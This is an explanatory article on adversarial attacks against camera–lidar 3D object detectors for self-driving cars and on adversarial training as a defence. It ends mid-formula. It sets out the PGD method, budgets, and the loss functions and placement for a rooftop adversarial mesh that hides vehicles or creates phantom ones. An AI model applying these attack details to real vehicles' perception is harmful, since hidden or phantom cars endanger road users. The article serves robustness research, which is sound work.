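# Adversarial training of camera–lidar 3D object detectors for driving

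## Camera–lidar detectors, attacks on them, and adversarial training

A camera–lidar 3D object detector is a neural network that locates cars, pedestrians and other road users around a self-driving vehicle and puts a three-dimensional box around each. It is called a fusion detector because it combines camera images with distance measurements from a lidar, a scanner that times the reflections of its own laser pulses. Like other neural networks, a fusion detector is vulnerable to deliberate changes to its input. These changes, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can make it miss a car or detect one on an empty stretch of road.

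Adversarial training is the usual defence. Developers alter the training data to raise the network's error, and train the network to give the right answer anyway. In some experiments on fusion detectors, attacks that used to succeed mostly fail after adversarial training, but in others the network becomes easier to fool. The results depend largely on how the detector combines its inputs, what the attacker is allowed to change and how the researchers measure performance.

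### Two sensors, one set of boxes

Much of the research uses nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a recording car with six colour cameras and a spinning lidar. Each camera image has 1600 by 900 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. An image therefore contains about 4.3 million colour values but no distance measurements.

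The lidar fires 32 beams at different vertical angles and turns 20 times a second. Each reflection gives a point with three coordinates in metres, accurate to about 2 centimetres. The sensor records up to 1.4 million points a second, so one full turn, called a sweep, holds at most 70,000. The number of points on an object falls quickly with distance, from up to 12,000 at 3 metres to up to 100 at 80 metres.

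To combine camera and lidar data, the software has to match the pixels and lidar points that belong to the same object. It does this using the sensors' known positions and angles and the time of each recording. The nuScenes car triggers each camera as the lidar sweeps past the middle of that camera's view. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) puts the remaining time gap at about 5 milliseconds or less, in which a vehicle at 10 metres a second travels 5 centimetres. Even with perfect timing, parallax remains because the camera and lidar are in different places, so a lidar point from a wall behind a parked car can project onto a pixel that shows the car.

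The detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a centre, a width, length and height, a heading angle, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score.

Detectors differ in where they combine camera and lidar data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, built two versions of the image detector YOLOv4 to compare early and late fusion. They turned the lidar points into a depth map, an image whose pixels hold distances, and filled the gaps from the nearest measured point. A second map recorded each filled-in pixel's distance from the nearest real measurement. YOLO-Early, the early-fusion version, stacks these two maps on the three colour channels and feeds the five-channel image to a single network, with no separate camera and lidar branches. YOLO-Late, the late-fusion version, has a separate feature extractor for each sensor.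 It joins the two sets of features, the internal numbers that describe what lies where, shortly before it predicts boxes. Both versions predict 2D boxes on the image, so their results may not fully apply to detectors that predict 3D boxes.

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked the detector MMF in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*. MMF places boxes in 3D space, viewed from above. It has a branch for each sensor and projects the image features into 3D, where it combines them with the lidar features. The projection relies on matching lidar points to pixels, and an error of a few pixels can attach a near object's features to a point far behind it.

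*BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) combines camera and lidar features in a shared bird's-eye-view grid, a flat map of the ground around the vehicle. The camera branch estimates the depth of each part of the image and spreads the image features over the grid accordingly. The lidar features go into the same grid, and a convolutional network fuses the two sets of features before the final stages predict boxes. TransFusion, which is often tested alongside BEVFusion for robustness, relies on lidar for its initial estimates of object locations and then uses image features. In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues attribute several differences between the two detectors under attack to this design choice.

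### Keeping score

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box fits the true one. It is the area, or volume in 3D, that the two boxes share, divided by the total they cover together. For example, suppose a car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the predicted box is the right size but 0.8 metres too far forward. Seen from above, the boxes share 3.2 × 2 = 6.4 square metres and cover 8 + 8 − 6.4 = 9.6, so the IoU is 0.67. This prediction counts as a miss on KITTI, an older driving dataset, where the threshold is 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and bicycles. For a pedestrian half a metre across, the same 0.8-metre error gives an IoU of zero because the boxes don't overlap.

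Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence score required for a box to count raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting precision–recall curve, and mAP is the mean of AP over the object classes.

In nuScenes, a predicted box matches a true box if their centres are close enough on the ground plane, regardless of overlap. Caesar and colleagues chose this rule partly because small objects easily get an IoU of zero, and partly because camera-only detectors tend to misjudge distance. They compute AP at distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and average the results. The misplaced car above fails at 0.5 metres but passes at the other three. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) uses the same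 protocol and notes that it excludes objects with no lidar or radar returns.

The nuScenes detection score, NDS, adds the quality of the matched boxes:

$$\mathrm{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big(5\,\mathrm{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,e_k)\big)\Big)$$

The five errors $e_k$ concern position (in metres), size, heading (in radians), velocity (in metres a second) and attributes such as sitting or standing. Caesar and colleagues compared PointPillars, a lidar-only detector, with MonoDIS, which uses only cameras. Their mAP was nearly the same, 30.5 and 30.4 per cent, but PointPillars had an NDS of 45.3 and MonoDIS 38.4. MonoDIS had an average velocity error of 1.55 metres a second. The NDS caps each error at 1, so the velocity term added nothing to MonoDIS's score.

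A detector that misses most objects under attack can still score well on NDS if it places the rest accurately, because the five errors in NDS are computed only from matched boxes. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, an attack on the camera images cut BEVFusion's mAP from 68.5 to 7.5, while its NDS fell from 71.4 to 36.1. Fewer than 4 of those 36 points came from mAP. This makes mAP the better measure of how many objects an attack conceals.

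Attack success rate measures only the errors that the attack causes. Tu and colleagues put an adversarial object on a vehicle and record a false negative if the detector found that vehicle before (with an IoU above 0.7) and no longer does. They record a false positive if a new box appears that has an IoU below 0.3 with every real object and overlaps none of the earlier detections. Suppose they test 120 vehicles, of which the detector had found 100 beforehand. If it now misses 30 of those 100, the false-negative success rate is 30 per cent, since the 20 vehicles it had already missed are excluded. If 18 of the 120 tests produce a phantom vehicle, the false-positive success rate is 15 per cent. If 6 tests produce both errors, 30 + 18 − 6 = 42 of the 120 tests succeeded, and the overall success rate is 35 per cent.

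A low attack success rate can make a poor detector look robust. Suppose adversarial training makes the detector report so few objects that it finds only 60 of the 120 vehicles on clean data, and the attack then conceals 6 of those 60. The false-negative success rate has dropped from 30 to 10 per cent, but the detector now misses 66 vehicles under attack, up from 50 before training. A success rate therefore needs to be reported with AP on clean data, as Tu and colleagues do. Wang and colleagues instead report mAP under attack, which would reveal this detector's poor performance but doesn't separate the network's original accuracy from the loss caused by the attack. This difference in metrics is partly why the two groups' findings are hard to compare.

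### What an attacker may change

The classic attack is a pixel perturbation, in which the attacker raises or lowers every colour value in the image by at most a small budget $\epsilon$. This attack needs access to the data inside the vehicle, since nobody can adjust every pixel from the roadside.

Patch attacks are visible, but more practical than invisible ones. The attacker picks a small region and fills it with any colours, much as one might stick a printed sheet on a car door. Zhu and colleagues write the altered image as $(1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$, where $x$ is the image, $\delta$ is the pattern, and $m$ is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Their patches cover between 1 and 10 per cent of the box around an object in the image. Wang and colleagues also use a mask, but for a milder attack that keeps the small budget per pixel and changes only the pixels inside the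 boxes around cars. They call this attack physically realisable, which is generous because it still changes the data, although it is closer to a physical attack than a change to the whole image is.

An attacker can move, add or remove lidar points. Moving points at will is easy in software but hard on the road, because a lidar fires its beams at fixed angles and cannot return a point from just anywhere. Tu and colleagues raise this objection to much of the earlier work. Spoofing, in which the attacker makes the sensor itself record extra points, is closer to a practical attack.

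An attacker can use an adversarial mesh, a surface made of small triangles, to attack both the camera and the lidar with one object. The attacker optimises the positions of the triangles' corners, and sometimes the colours of their faces, while a simulator computes what each sensor would record if the object stood in the scene. The two recordings are consistent because they come from the same object. Perturbing the image and the lidar points separately does not guarantee this, and the combined result may describe an object that could not exist.

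Threat models also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how each input value affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the weights, but may build the attack on a different network and hope that it also works on the target. Zhu and colleagues found that this works better between detectors with similar architectures.

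Most pixel attacks are made for a single scene, which the attacker would have to know in advance. A universal attack uses one fixed pattern or object for every scene, which is far more practical but harder to make effective. Zhu and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on BEVFusion, using patches a tenth the size of the object's box. When they optimised a new patch for each object in each frame, mAP fell from 68.5 to 29.1. When they used one patch per object class in every frame, it fell only to 61.4.

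### One step of PGD

Projected gradient descent, PGD, is the attack behind most of these experiments. A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is, and the gradient of the loss with respect to an input value tells the attacker whether raising that value makes things worse. PGD takes a small step in the harmful direction, clips the result to the budget, and repeats:

$$x' \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{\,x\pm\epsilon}\big(x' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'}L)\big)$$

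Here $x$ is the clean value, $x'$ the altered one, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size.

Suppose a pixel has a red value of 120, the budget is 2 colour levels and the step is 1. The gradient is +0.03, so more red raises the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so the new value is 121. A second step in the same direction gives 122. A third would give 123, which is over the budget, so PGD clips it to 122.

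A lidar point works the same way in three coordinates. Let it lie 20.00 metres ahead, 3.00 metres to the left and 0.50 metres up, with a budget of 0.3 metres per coordinate and a step of 0.1. If the gradient is (−0.8, +0.2, +0.1), the signs are minus, plus and plus, and the point goes to (19.90, 3.10, 0.60). After three such steps it reaches the limit at (19.70, 3.30, 0.80). The budget applies to each coordinate separately, so the point has by then travelled 0.52 metres in a straight line. (The sum assumes that a gradient for the point exists, which is less simple in networks that first sort points into voxels, small cells of space.)

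Wang and colleagues trained with budgets of 2 levels for the camera and 0.3 metres for the lidar, and they warn that perturbations of the two inputs are not directly comparable. As a share of the sensor's range, the camera budget is larger, at 0.8 per cent (2 levels out of 255) against 0.4 per cent for the lidar (0.3 metres out of the 70-metre range of the nuScenes lidar). Relative to the sensor's accuracy, the lidar budget is large, at 15 times the 2 centimetres by which a point is normally off, while a person would struggle to see a change of two colour levels. An image also has more values to change, with 4.3 million against about 210,000 coordinates in a full lidar sweep. None of these measures is the right one for comparing the budgets. If a detector withstands a lidar attack at 0.3 metres but fails under a camera attack at 2 levels, that result applies only to those two budgets, and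 other budgets might reverse the order.

### The min-max objective and its cost

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For an image $x_I$, a lidar sweep $x_L$ and the correct boxes $y$, the aim is to find network weights

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_I\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\;\|\delta_L\|_\infty\le\gamma} L\big(f(x_I+m_I\odot\delta_I,\; x_L+m_L\odot\delta_L;\,\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

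Here $f$ is the detector, $\delta_I$ and $\delta_L$ are the changes to the image and the lidar points, and $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ are the limits on those changes, in colour levels and metres respectively. The masks $m_I$ and $m_L$ mark where the attacker may make changes. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest single change, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data.

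The inner problem is to find the changes within the budgets that maximize the loss while the weights are fixed, which PGD solves approximately. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to minimize the loss on the perturbed data. Training alternates between the two. Joint adversarial training lets both $\delta_I$ and $\delta_L$ vary, while single-input adversarial training sets one of them to zero, so the network trains against attacks on the camera alone or on the lidar alone. The masks also determine which attacks the network trains against, such as changes to the whole image or only changes inside car boxes.

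The inner problem takes up most of the time in adversarial training. Each PGD step requires a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Ordinary training needs one such pair of passes per weight update, while adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs eleven.

One-step adversarial training cuts this to two. Wang and colleagues took the method from Wong, Rice and Kolter. It starts from a random point within the budget, takes one large step in the direction of the gradient's sign (the older fast gradient sign method, FGSM), and trains on the result. A single step may solve the inner problem badly. When Zhu and colleagues attacked BEVFusion's images with a budget of 2 levels, FGSM brought mAP down to 46.2 and ten-step PGD brought it down to 19.1. At 8 levels, FGSM did less damage, with an mAP of 50.6. Zhu and colleagues attribute such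 rises to the very uneven shape of the loss, on which a long step can overshoot. These attacks were on a finished network, so they do not measure how well one-step training works, but they raise the possibility that it trains the network against fairly weak attacks.

Even one step of optimizing an adversarial mesh takes a lot of computation. Tu and colleagues place the mesh on a car's roof, which their method finds by estimating the car's shape from its lidar points. The method then traces the lidar's beams to see which of them hit the mesh, and where a beam has both a new point and an old one, it keeps the nearer. For the camera, it draws the mesh into the image under simulated sunlight, and a separate network estimates the depth of every pixel so that nearer objects can cover the mesh. It then runs the detector and computes the gradient back through the detector and the rendering to the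 mesh's vertices and colours. Because the mesh is meant to be universal, making a strong one takes many such steps over many different vehicles, and the min-max formula, read strictly, would require a new mesh at every update of the detector's weights.

Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues devised for ordinary images, stores the perturbation and keeps improving it from one training step to the next instead of starting over. Tu and colleagues adapt the idea to the mesh by keeping one object throughout training and updating it five times for each update of the detector. This suits a universal attack because an object meant for every vehicle is still useful on the next batch of scenes. However, the detector trains against only one gradually changing object, so its resistance to the final version is weak evidence of robustness. A proper test freezes the finished detector's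 weights and optimises a new object against it from scratch.

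## The case that adversarial training works: an object on a car roof

The best evidence that adversarial training can protect a fusion detector comes from Tu and colleagues at Uber's self-driving unit. They designed an object that fits on any car's roof and often makes the detector MMF miss the car. The attack succeeded in half of tests on the ordinary detector, and in about one in nine after adversarial training and a change to the camera branch. Nearly all of this gain came from fewer missed vehicles, while false detections fell much less. It is unclear how well the trained detector would perform against a newly made object.

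### One object for two sensors

Tu and colleagues chose a solid object because they doubted that earlier attacks on fusion detectors could be carried out on a road. Wang and colleagues changed the image and the lidar points separately, so the points on the back of a van might move 0.3 metres to the left while the pixels still showed the van where it was. Another group optimised an object's shape but not its colours, which gave the attacker little influence over the camera. Neither attack was universal.

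The objection is sound with regard to practical danger, but separate perturbations are still useful for testing. A detector that withstood every combination of pixel changes and point shifts up to some size would also withstand the physically possible ones. Those combinations do not include the rooftop object, which can replace a patch of sky with bright colours and add lidar points where there were none. So robustness to small separate changes does not guarantee robustness to the object, or vice versa.

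The idea of using the roof comes from *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020), which describes an attack on lidar-only detectors. An object on a roof stays in place, keeps clear of other traffic, and is less likely than one on the bonnet to be hidden behind another vehicle. People also carry furniture, canoes and bicycles on their cars, so a detector should cope with strange cargo even when there is no attacker.

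### Putting the object into the data

To find each car's roof, Tu and colleagues fit a complete car shape to its lidar points, which cover only the parts that face the sensor. They start from a library of vehicle models and describe each one by a signed distance function, which gives the distance from any point in space to the car's surface and equals zero on the surface itself. Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, reduces each shape to 32 numbers. For each car in the driving data, they look for the 32 numbers $z$ whose surface lies closest to the lidar points $p$:

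$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_p H(p;z)^2$$

Here $H$ is the signed distance. Points 2, 3 and 10 centimetres from the surface add 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0.01 square metres to the sum, so the farthest point adds the most. The search takes 200 gradient steps.

Distant or partly hidden cars often have too few points for a good fit. If the mean squared distance is above 0.02 square metres (a typical error of 14 centimetres), the method uses the top of the car's labelled box as the roof. Otherwise it uses the top 20 centimetres of the fitted shape. It then places the object in the centre of the roof, turned to match the car's heading.

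The object starts as a rough sphere with 162 corners and 320 triangular faces, and each face has a 5 by 5 grid of colours. The attacker can adjust 486 coordinates and 24,000 colour values. A pixel attack can adjust far more values, but each by only a few levels, while a face of the object can go from black to white.

Tu and colleagues trace simulated lidar beams at the same angles as the real sensor's. If a beam that originally returned from a building 40 metres away now hits the object at 22 metres, a point at 22 metres replaces the one at 40 in the sweep. Moving a corner of the triangle that the beam hits slides the new point along the beam, so the attacker can use the gradient for that point to work out how to move the corner.

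Useful gradients are harder to get when drawing the object into the image. An ordinary renderer, the program that turns a 3D shape into pixels, gives each pixel the colour of the nearest triangle that covers it. Moving a corner slightly usually doesn't change which triangle that is, so the gradient gives almost no information about how to change the shape. Tu and colleagues use SoftRas, a renderer that softens the edges and lets each triangle slightly affect the pixels around it, even where another triangle is in front. They draw the object as the real camera would see it, using that camera's position, angle and lens settings.

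The simulation needs depth estimates for the image because something, such as a lamp post, may stand in front of the object. A network starts from the lidar points projected onto the image and estimates the depth of the remaining pixels. This network is only part of the simulation, and the attack does not target it.

The simulation leaves out shadows, transparency and reflective materials because Tu and colleagues thought modelling them would take too much computation. They report no test with a real object. A glossy surface could change both an object's colour in the image and the strength of its lidar return, so the success rates may not be exactly the same for a real object.

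### Hiding one car and inventing others

A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each car before it settles on one. If the attack lowered the confidence of only the best box, the next best could take its place. The attack therefore lowers the confidence of every proposed box that overlaps the true one and has a confidence above 0.1, by minimising the false-negative loss

$$L_{\mathrm{fn}} = -\sum_{b} \mathrm{IoU}(b,b^*)\,\log\big(1-s(b)\big)$$

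where $b^*$ is the true box and $s(b)$ is the confidence of the proposed box $b$. Suppose one proposal has an IoU of 0.8 with the true box and a confidence of 0.9. It adds 0.8 × 2.30 = 1.84 to the loss. If the attack lowers its confidence to 0.2, it adds only 0.18. A poorer proposal with an IoU of 0.3 and the same confidence of 0.9 would add 0.69, so the attack concentrates on the boxes that fit the car best.

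The false-positive loss works in the opposite direction, on proposals that overlap no real object at all:

$$L_{\mathrm{fp}} = \sum_{b} \log\big(1-s(b)\big)$$

A phantom box adds −0.11 to the loss at a confidence of 0.1 and −2.30 at a confidence of 0.9, so minimising the loss makes the detector more confident in cars that do not exist.

A third term, $L_{\mathrm{lap}}$, keeps the surface smooth. For each corner of the mesh, it takes the distance to the average position of the neighbouring corners, squares it, and adds up the results. A corner that sticks out 20 centimetres adds 0.04 if the coordinates are in metres. The full objective is

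$$L = L_{\mathrm{fn}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{fp}} L_{\mathrm{fp}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{lap}} L_{\mathrm{lap}}$$

with $\lambda_{\mathrm{fp}} = 1$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{lap}} = 0.001$. After weighting, the protruding corner adds just 0.00004, compared with 1.84 for one confident proposal, so smoothness is at most a mild preference.

The size limits matter more. They keep each corner's coordinates within 0.8 metres of zero lengthwise and sideways and within 0.5 metres vertically, so the object can be up to 1.6 metres long, 1.6 metres wide and 1 metre tall. That is large for cargo, but not absurdly so. When Tu and colleagues varied the limit from 0.3 to 0.8 metres in all three directions, larger objects worked better, mostly because they hid more cars.

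The attacker makes the object universal by minimising the average of $L$ over all the vehicles in the training data. The method is a form of PGD with the size limits as the budget, but its steps come from Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each value.

### Training the detector

During free adversarial training, the detector trains on cars with the current object on their roofs and learns to produce the boxes it would have produced without the object. The training updates the object five times for each update of the detector's weights.

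The 2020 lidar experiments used only one object update per weight update and periodically restarted from a new random object, which exposed the detector to a wider range of shapes. Tu and colleagues left out these restarts in the fusion experiments. If the detector gradually forgets earlier versions of the object, an attacker might succeed with an object that resembles one of them.

They then added feature denoising, a method that Xie and colleagues proposed in 2019. An attack on the image also distorts the features that the network computes from it, and these distortions can grow from one layer to the next. A denoising block replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over the other positions, where similar positions get more weight:

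$$\hat h_i = \frac{\sum_j w(h_i,h_j)\,h_j}{\sum_j w(h_i,h_j)}$$

$h_i$ stands for the features at position $i$, and $w$ is larger when two positions have similar features. Suppose a feature should be about 1 all over a car door. At three positions it is 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, but at a fourth the attack has raised it to 2.0. If the fourth position gets a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, its new value is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.2 × (1.0 + 1.1 + 0.9) = 1.4, which reduces the error from 1.0 to 0.4.

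Averaging can also blur useful detail, so the original design adds a processed version of the average back to the unaveraged features. The network learns how much to rely on each. Tu and colleagues put a denoising block after every residual block (a standard group of layers) in the camera branch. They left the lidar branch unchanged because their attack worked mainly through the camera.

Averaging has a weakness against a rooftop object. The object covers a whole patch of the image with adversarial colours, so a distorted position may be averaged mostly with others that are just as distorted. Tu and colleagues tested denoising only together with adversarial training, so its effect alone is unknown.

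### Half of attacks, then a ninth

The defence experiments used XENITH, a private dataset that self-driving cars recorded during the day in North American cities. It covers objects up to 70 metres ahead and 40 metres to either side. It has 77,818 vehicle instances, but the number of distinct vehicles is smaller because each one is counted in every frame where it appears.

| Object on the roof | Detector | Missed vehicles | False detections | Overall attack success |
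|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 5.06% | 4.15% | 9.17% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 43.15% | 11.77% | 49.76% |
| Adversarial | JPEG compression of the images | 43.19% | 9.45% | 49.60% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial training | 7.83% | 8.29% | 14.97% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial training and feature denoising | 3.57% | 7.53% | 10.82% |

Adversarial training alone reduced overall attack success by 70 per cent, and adding feature denoising brought the reduction to 78 per cent. AP on clean data fell by less than one percentage point, so the low attack success rates are not due to the detector finding few cars even without an attack.

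JPEG compression, which discards fine detail in an image and with it some kinds of adversarial noise, made almost no difference here. Tu and colleagues suggest that an object optimised for many positions and viewing angles cannot depend on fine detail. JPEG compression's failure also makes the result for adversarial training more impressive, because it shows that the attack can survive some changes to the image.

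Adversarial training and denoising together cut the share of vehicles missed from 43.15 to 3.57 per cent, a reduction of 92 per cent. Denoising more than halved the misses that remained after adversarial training, from 7.83 to 3.57 per cent. The trained detector missed fewer cars with the adversarial object on their roofs than the ordinary detector missed with a random object on theirs.

A box counts as a detection only if its IoU is above 0.7, so some of the "hidden" cars may still have had a box in slightly the wrong place. Tu and colleagues plot how many cars the ordinary detector found at a range of IoU thresholds, but they give results for the adversarially trained detectors only at 0.7. A box half a metre out of place is more useful to a planner than no box, but the published rates don't distinguish between the two cases.

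False detections fell from 11.77 to 7.53 per cent, a reduction of only 36 per cent. They were involved in about a quarter of the successful attacks on the ordinary detector, but in 70 per cent of those on the detector with both defences. Tu and colleagues attribute many of the remaining false detections to the way MMF matches pixels to lidar points, which adversarial training does not fix.

Even the 36 per cent figure may exaggerate the effect. JPEG compression, which did not reduce missed vehicles, lowered false detections to 9.45 per cent, two thirds of the improvement achieved by adversarial training alone. In the supplement, Tu and colleagues also retrained MMF without any defence while varying the number of lidar points it uses to look up image features. False detections ranged from 7.13 to 13.35 per cent with no clear trend, so one of these undefended detectors had fewer false detections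 than the detector with both defences. The reduction could be mostly chance variation between trained networks.

The same comparison strengthens the case on missed vehicles. Across the retrained fusion detectors, the rate ranged from 25.80 to 59.25 per cent, so an unrelated design choice can change it a lot. But 3.57 per cent is far below that range, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Which object did they test it with?

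These results depend heavily on which object the researchers used against the trained detectors. Tu and colleagues do not say in the paper or its supplement whether they optimised a new object against each finished detector. They may instead have reused the object made for the ordinary detector or the last version from training, either of which would be an easier test.

An object made for one detector can lose much of its effect on another, even when the other has no defence. Tu and colleagues made an object for the version of MMF trained on KITTI and used it against the ordinary XENITH detector. It succeeded in 16.88 per cent of tests, compared with 49.76 per cent for the object made for that detector. The lower figure is close to the 14.97 per cent they report after adversarial training. If they tested the adversarially trained detector with the object made for the ordinary one, part of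 the apparent robustness may be due to the object no longer matching the network.

The comparison probably overstates the problem, because KITTI and XENITH have different cameras and sensors. Two detectors trained on the same data are more alike. In their 2020 experiments, Tu and colleagues trained two copies of the lidar detector PIXOR from different random starting points. Objects succeeded against the copy they were made for in 72 to 77 per cent of tests, and against the other copy in 54 to 74 per cent. Adversarial training changes a network more than a new random start does, but it is still hard to explain a fall from 43 to under 4 per cent by poor transfer alone.

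The evidence is mixed on whether Tu and colleagues reused the same object or optimised a new one for each detector. They explain the failure of JPEG compression by how the object was originally optimised, which suggests that they reused it, at least in that test. But in the supplement they attacked the retrained detectors with success rates of up to 62 per cent, which would be surprising for a reused object, and they evidently had the means to optimise a new one each time. Since the question remains open, 10.82 per cent is best read as a minimum for what an attacker could achieve against the trained detector.

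An attacker could also aim for false detections instead of missed vehicles. All the defence results appear to use the main setting, $\lambda_{\mathrm{fp}} = 1$, which mostly produces missed vehicles. In the supplement, Tu and colleagues found that with $\lambda_{\mathrm{fp}} = 10$ the attack causes more false detections but far fewer missed vehicles. Since the trained detector rarely misses a car, a sensible attacker would choose false detections, but Tu and colleagues report no such attack on it. This gap is serious because a phantom car can make a vehicle brake hard on an open road, though a missed car is usually worse.

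### One detector and one kind of object

Tu and colleagues tested a modified version of the published MMF detector. To make it faster, they removed the stage that refines the boxes, redesigned the network that extracts lidar features, and combined the camera and lidar features at one point in the network instead of four. This change in fusion might make the detector easier to protect, because corrupted image features have fewer ways into the rest of the network. It might also make the detector harder to protect, because the lidar branch may have fewer chances to correct those features. The experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities because they cover only one fusion design on XENITH.

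There is better evidence that the attack works elsewhere than that the defence does. On the public KITTI dataset, an adversarial object succeeded in 34.68 per cent of tests against MMF, compared with 7.64 per cent for a random one. Abdelfattah (2021) also put a mesh with an optimised shape and colouring on a car roof, and used it against both fusion detectors and cascaded ones, in which one network's output is the input to the next. So the danger is not limited to Uber's software. Tu and colleagues report results for the defence only on XENITH, and nobody without access to that dataset can repeat the experiment. Others could easily have checked the same test on KITTI.

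All the objects in these tests also began as the same sphere, had the same size limits and sat in the same place. Tu and colleagues warn that adversarial training may not protect against kinds of attack that were absent from the training. Their detector may have learned a fairly specific rule, that a brightly coloured lump about 1.5 metres above the road usually has a car underneath.

Ordinary training data contain few cars with objects on their roofs. In their 2020 lidar work, Tu and colleagues tried adding random objects to the training scenes, which they thought might generalise better than adversarial training because it does not depend on how the attacker optimises the object. The fusion experiments did not include a detector trained this way as a control, so their results cannot show how much of the improvement required adversarial objects rather than just more cars with luggage.

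## The case that adversarial training often fails in fusion networks

Wang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Tu and colleagues. They trained fusion detectors against small changes to the camera image or the lidar points, and many of the networks performed worse under attack than they had before this training. Training against attacks on one input also left the detectors weaker against attacks on the other. Training against attacks on both inputs at once helped only slightly. Most of these experiments used 2D detectors that receive the lidar data as a depth map, so they are only indirect evidence about 3D detectors.

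### Three detectors, six kinds of training

Two of the detectors were YOLO-Early and YOLO-Late, the early- and late-fusion versions of YOLOv4. The third was AVOD, an open-source 3D detector that combines the camera image with a bird's-eye map of the lidar points. It first proposes candidate boxes, then refines them. Wang and colleagues tested the YOLO detectors on 202 frames from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. They repeated the experiments on KITTI with 118 test frames, and ran AVOD only on KITTI.

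The researchers applied six kinds of adversarial training to each fusion detector. Four were single-input, attacking the whole image, the image inside the boxes around cars, the whole lidar sweep, or the lidar points inside car boxes. The other two were joint, attacking both inputs either everywhere or only inside car boxes. The training attacks took a single step, usually with budgets of 2 colour levels for images and 0.3 metres for lidar points. In the tests, the researchers attacked one input at a time and reported most results as curves of mAP against budget size.

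The project began with an easier task, deciding whether there was a car in the lane ahead within 20 metres. In *Towards Robust Sensor Fusion in Visual Perception*, Wang, Wu and Vorobeychik (2020) trained networks to do this with just 306 examples. Late fusion resisted camera attacks better than early fusion in that version. In the published study of detection, early fusion was more robust before adversarial training, and the two were about equal afterwards. The task, the networks and the data had all changed, so it is hard to say what caused the reversal, but it suggests that findings about fusion may not carry over from one set-up to the next.

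Results from 2D detectors call for particular caution because these detectors need lidar much less than 3D detectors do. They can find a car by its appearance alone, without working out how far away it is. On clean KITTI data, a camera-only YOLOv4 had an mAP of 44.1, and adding lidar raised this to only 47.8 with early fusion and 45.0 with late fusion. The early-fusion version, YOLO-Early, withstood lidar attacks on KITTI so well that Wang and colleagues suspect it made little use of the lidar data. If so, training it against lidar attacks would do little to make it more robust.

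### Attacks on the input used in training

Adversarial training raised the camera-only YOLOv4's mAP under camera attacks of up to 5 levels, more than twice the training budget. The fusion detectors showed no such improvement, and training on whole-image attacks usually lowered their mAP under camera attack. This is odd because they received the same image plus an untouched lidar input. They were still more robust than the camera-only detector, both before and after adversarial training.

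Training on lidar attacks had more mixed results. When the attacker could move any point in the sweep, YOLO-Early did clearly better after this training, whether the training attacks covered the whole sweep or only the points inside car boxes. When the attacker could move only the points inside car boxes, the ordinary fusion detectors did better than all the adversarially trained ones, and training on whole-sweep attacks hurt performance most.

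Some of that damage may come from lower accuracy on clean data rather than from the attack. Lidar attacks inside car boxes hardly affected the ordinary detectors, so their mAP under attack stayed close to their mAP on clean data. Suppose an ordinary detector drops from 48 to 47 mAP under such an attack, while an adversarially trained one scores 44 with or without it. Wang and colleagues would call the trained detector less robust because its mAP under attack is lower, even though the attack has no effect on it. Their measure is reasonable for someone choosing between detectors, since a missed car is dangerous whatever the cause, but it can't show that adversarial training made the attack more effective.

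Adversarial training on one input made AVOD, the only 3D detector in the study, slightly more robust to attacks on that input. The most surprising finding, that adversarial training can make a detector less robust to the kind of attack it was trained on, therefore comes only from the YOLO detectors.

White-box attacks may also make adversarial training look less effective than it would against a less informed attacker. Wang and colleagues trained the camera-only detector and YOLO-Early on whole-image attacks, then made camera attacks on the camera-only detector and used them on YOLO-Early. Such attacks did clearly less harm than before the training. However, the training had changed both networks, so YOLO-Early may have become more robust, or attacks made on the other detector may have suited it less well.

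### Harm to the other input

Wang and colleagues next attacked the input that had not been attacked during training. After training on whole-image attacks, the detectors were much more vulnerable to lidar attacks and less accurate on clean data. YOLO-Early generally did better than YOLO-Late in these tests. Training on camera attacks inside car boxes also did harm, but less.

Training on lidar attacks also made the detectors more vulnerable to camera attacks, though the harm was smaller. The one exception was YOLO-Late trained on lidar attacks inside car boxes, which resisted camera attacks as well as the ordinary version did. AVOD also became weaker on whichever input the training had not covered. This pattern is the study's best-supported finding because it appeared in three detectors and on two datasets. In AVOD, it also came with a gain on the trained input, a combination that a general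 loss of accuracy would not produce.

A simple mathematical model suggests why this happens. It comes from Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, who wanted fusion networks to cope with a fault in any one sensor. They suppose that the right answer $y$ depends on three kinds of information:

$$y = \beta_1^T z_1 + \beta_2^T z_2 + \beta_3^T z_3$$

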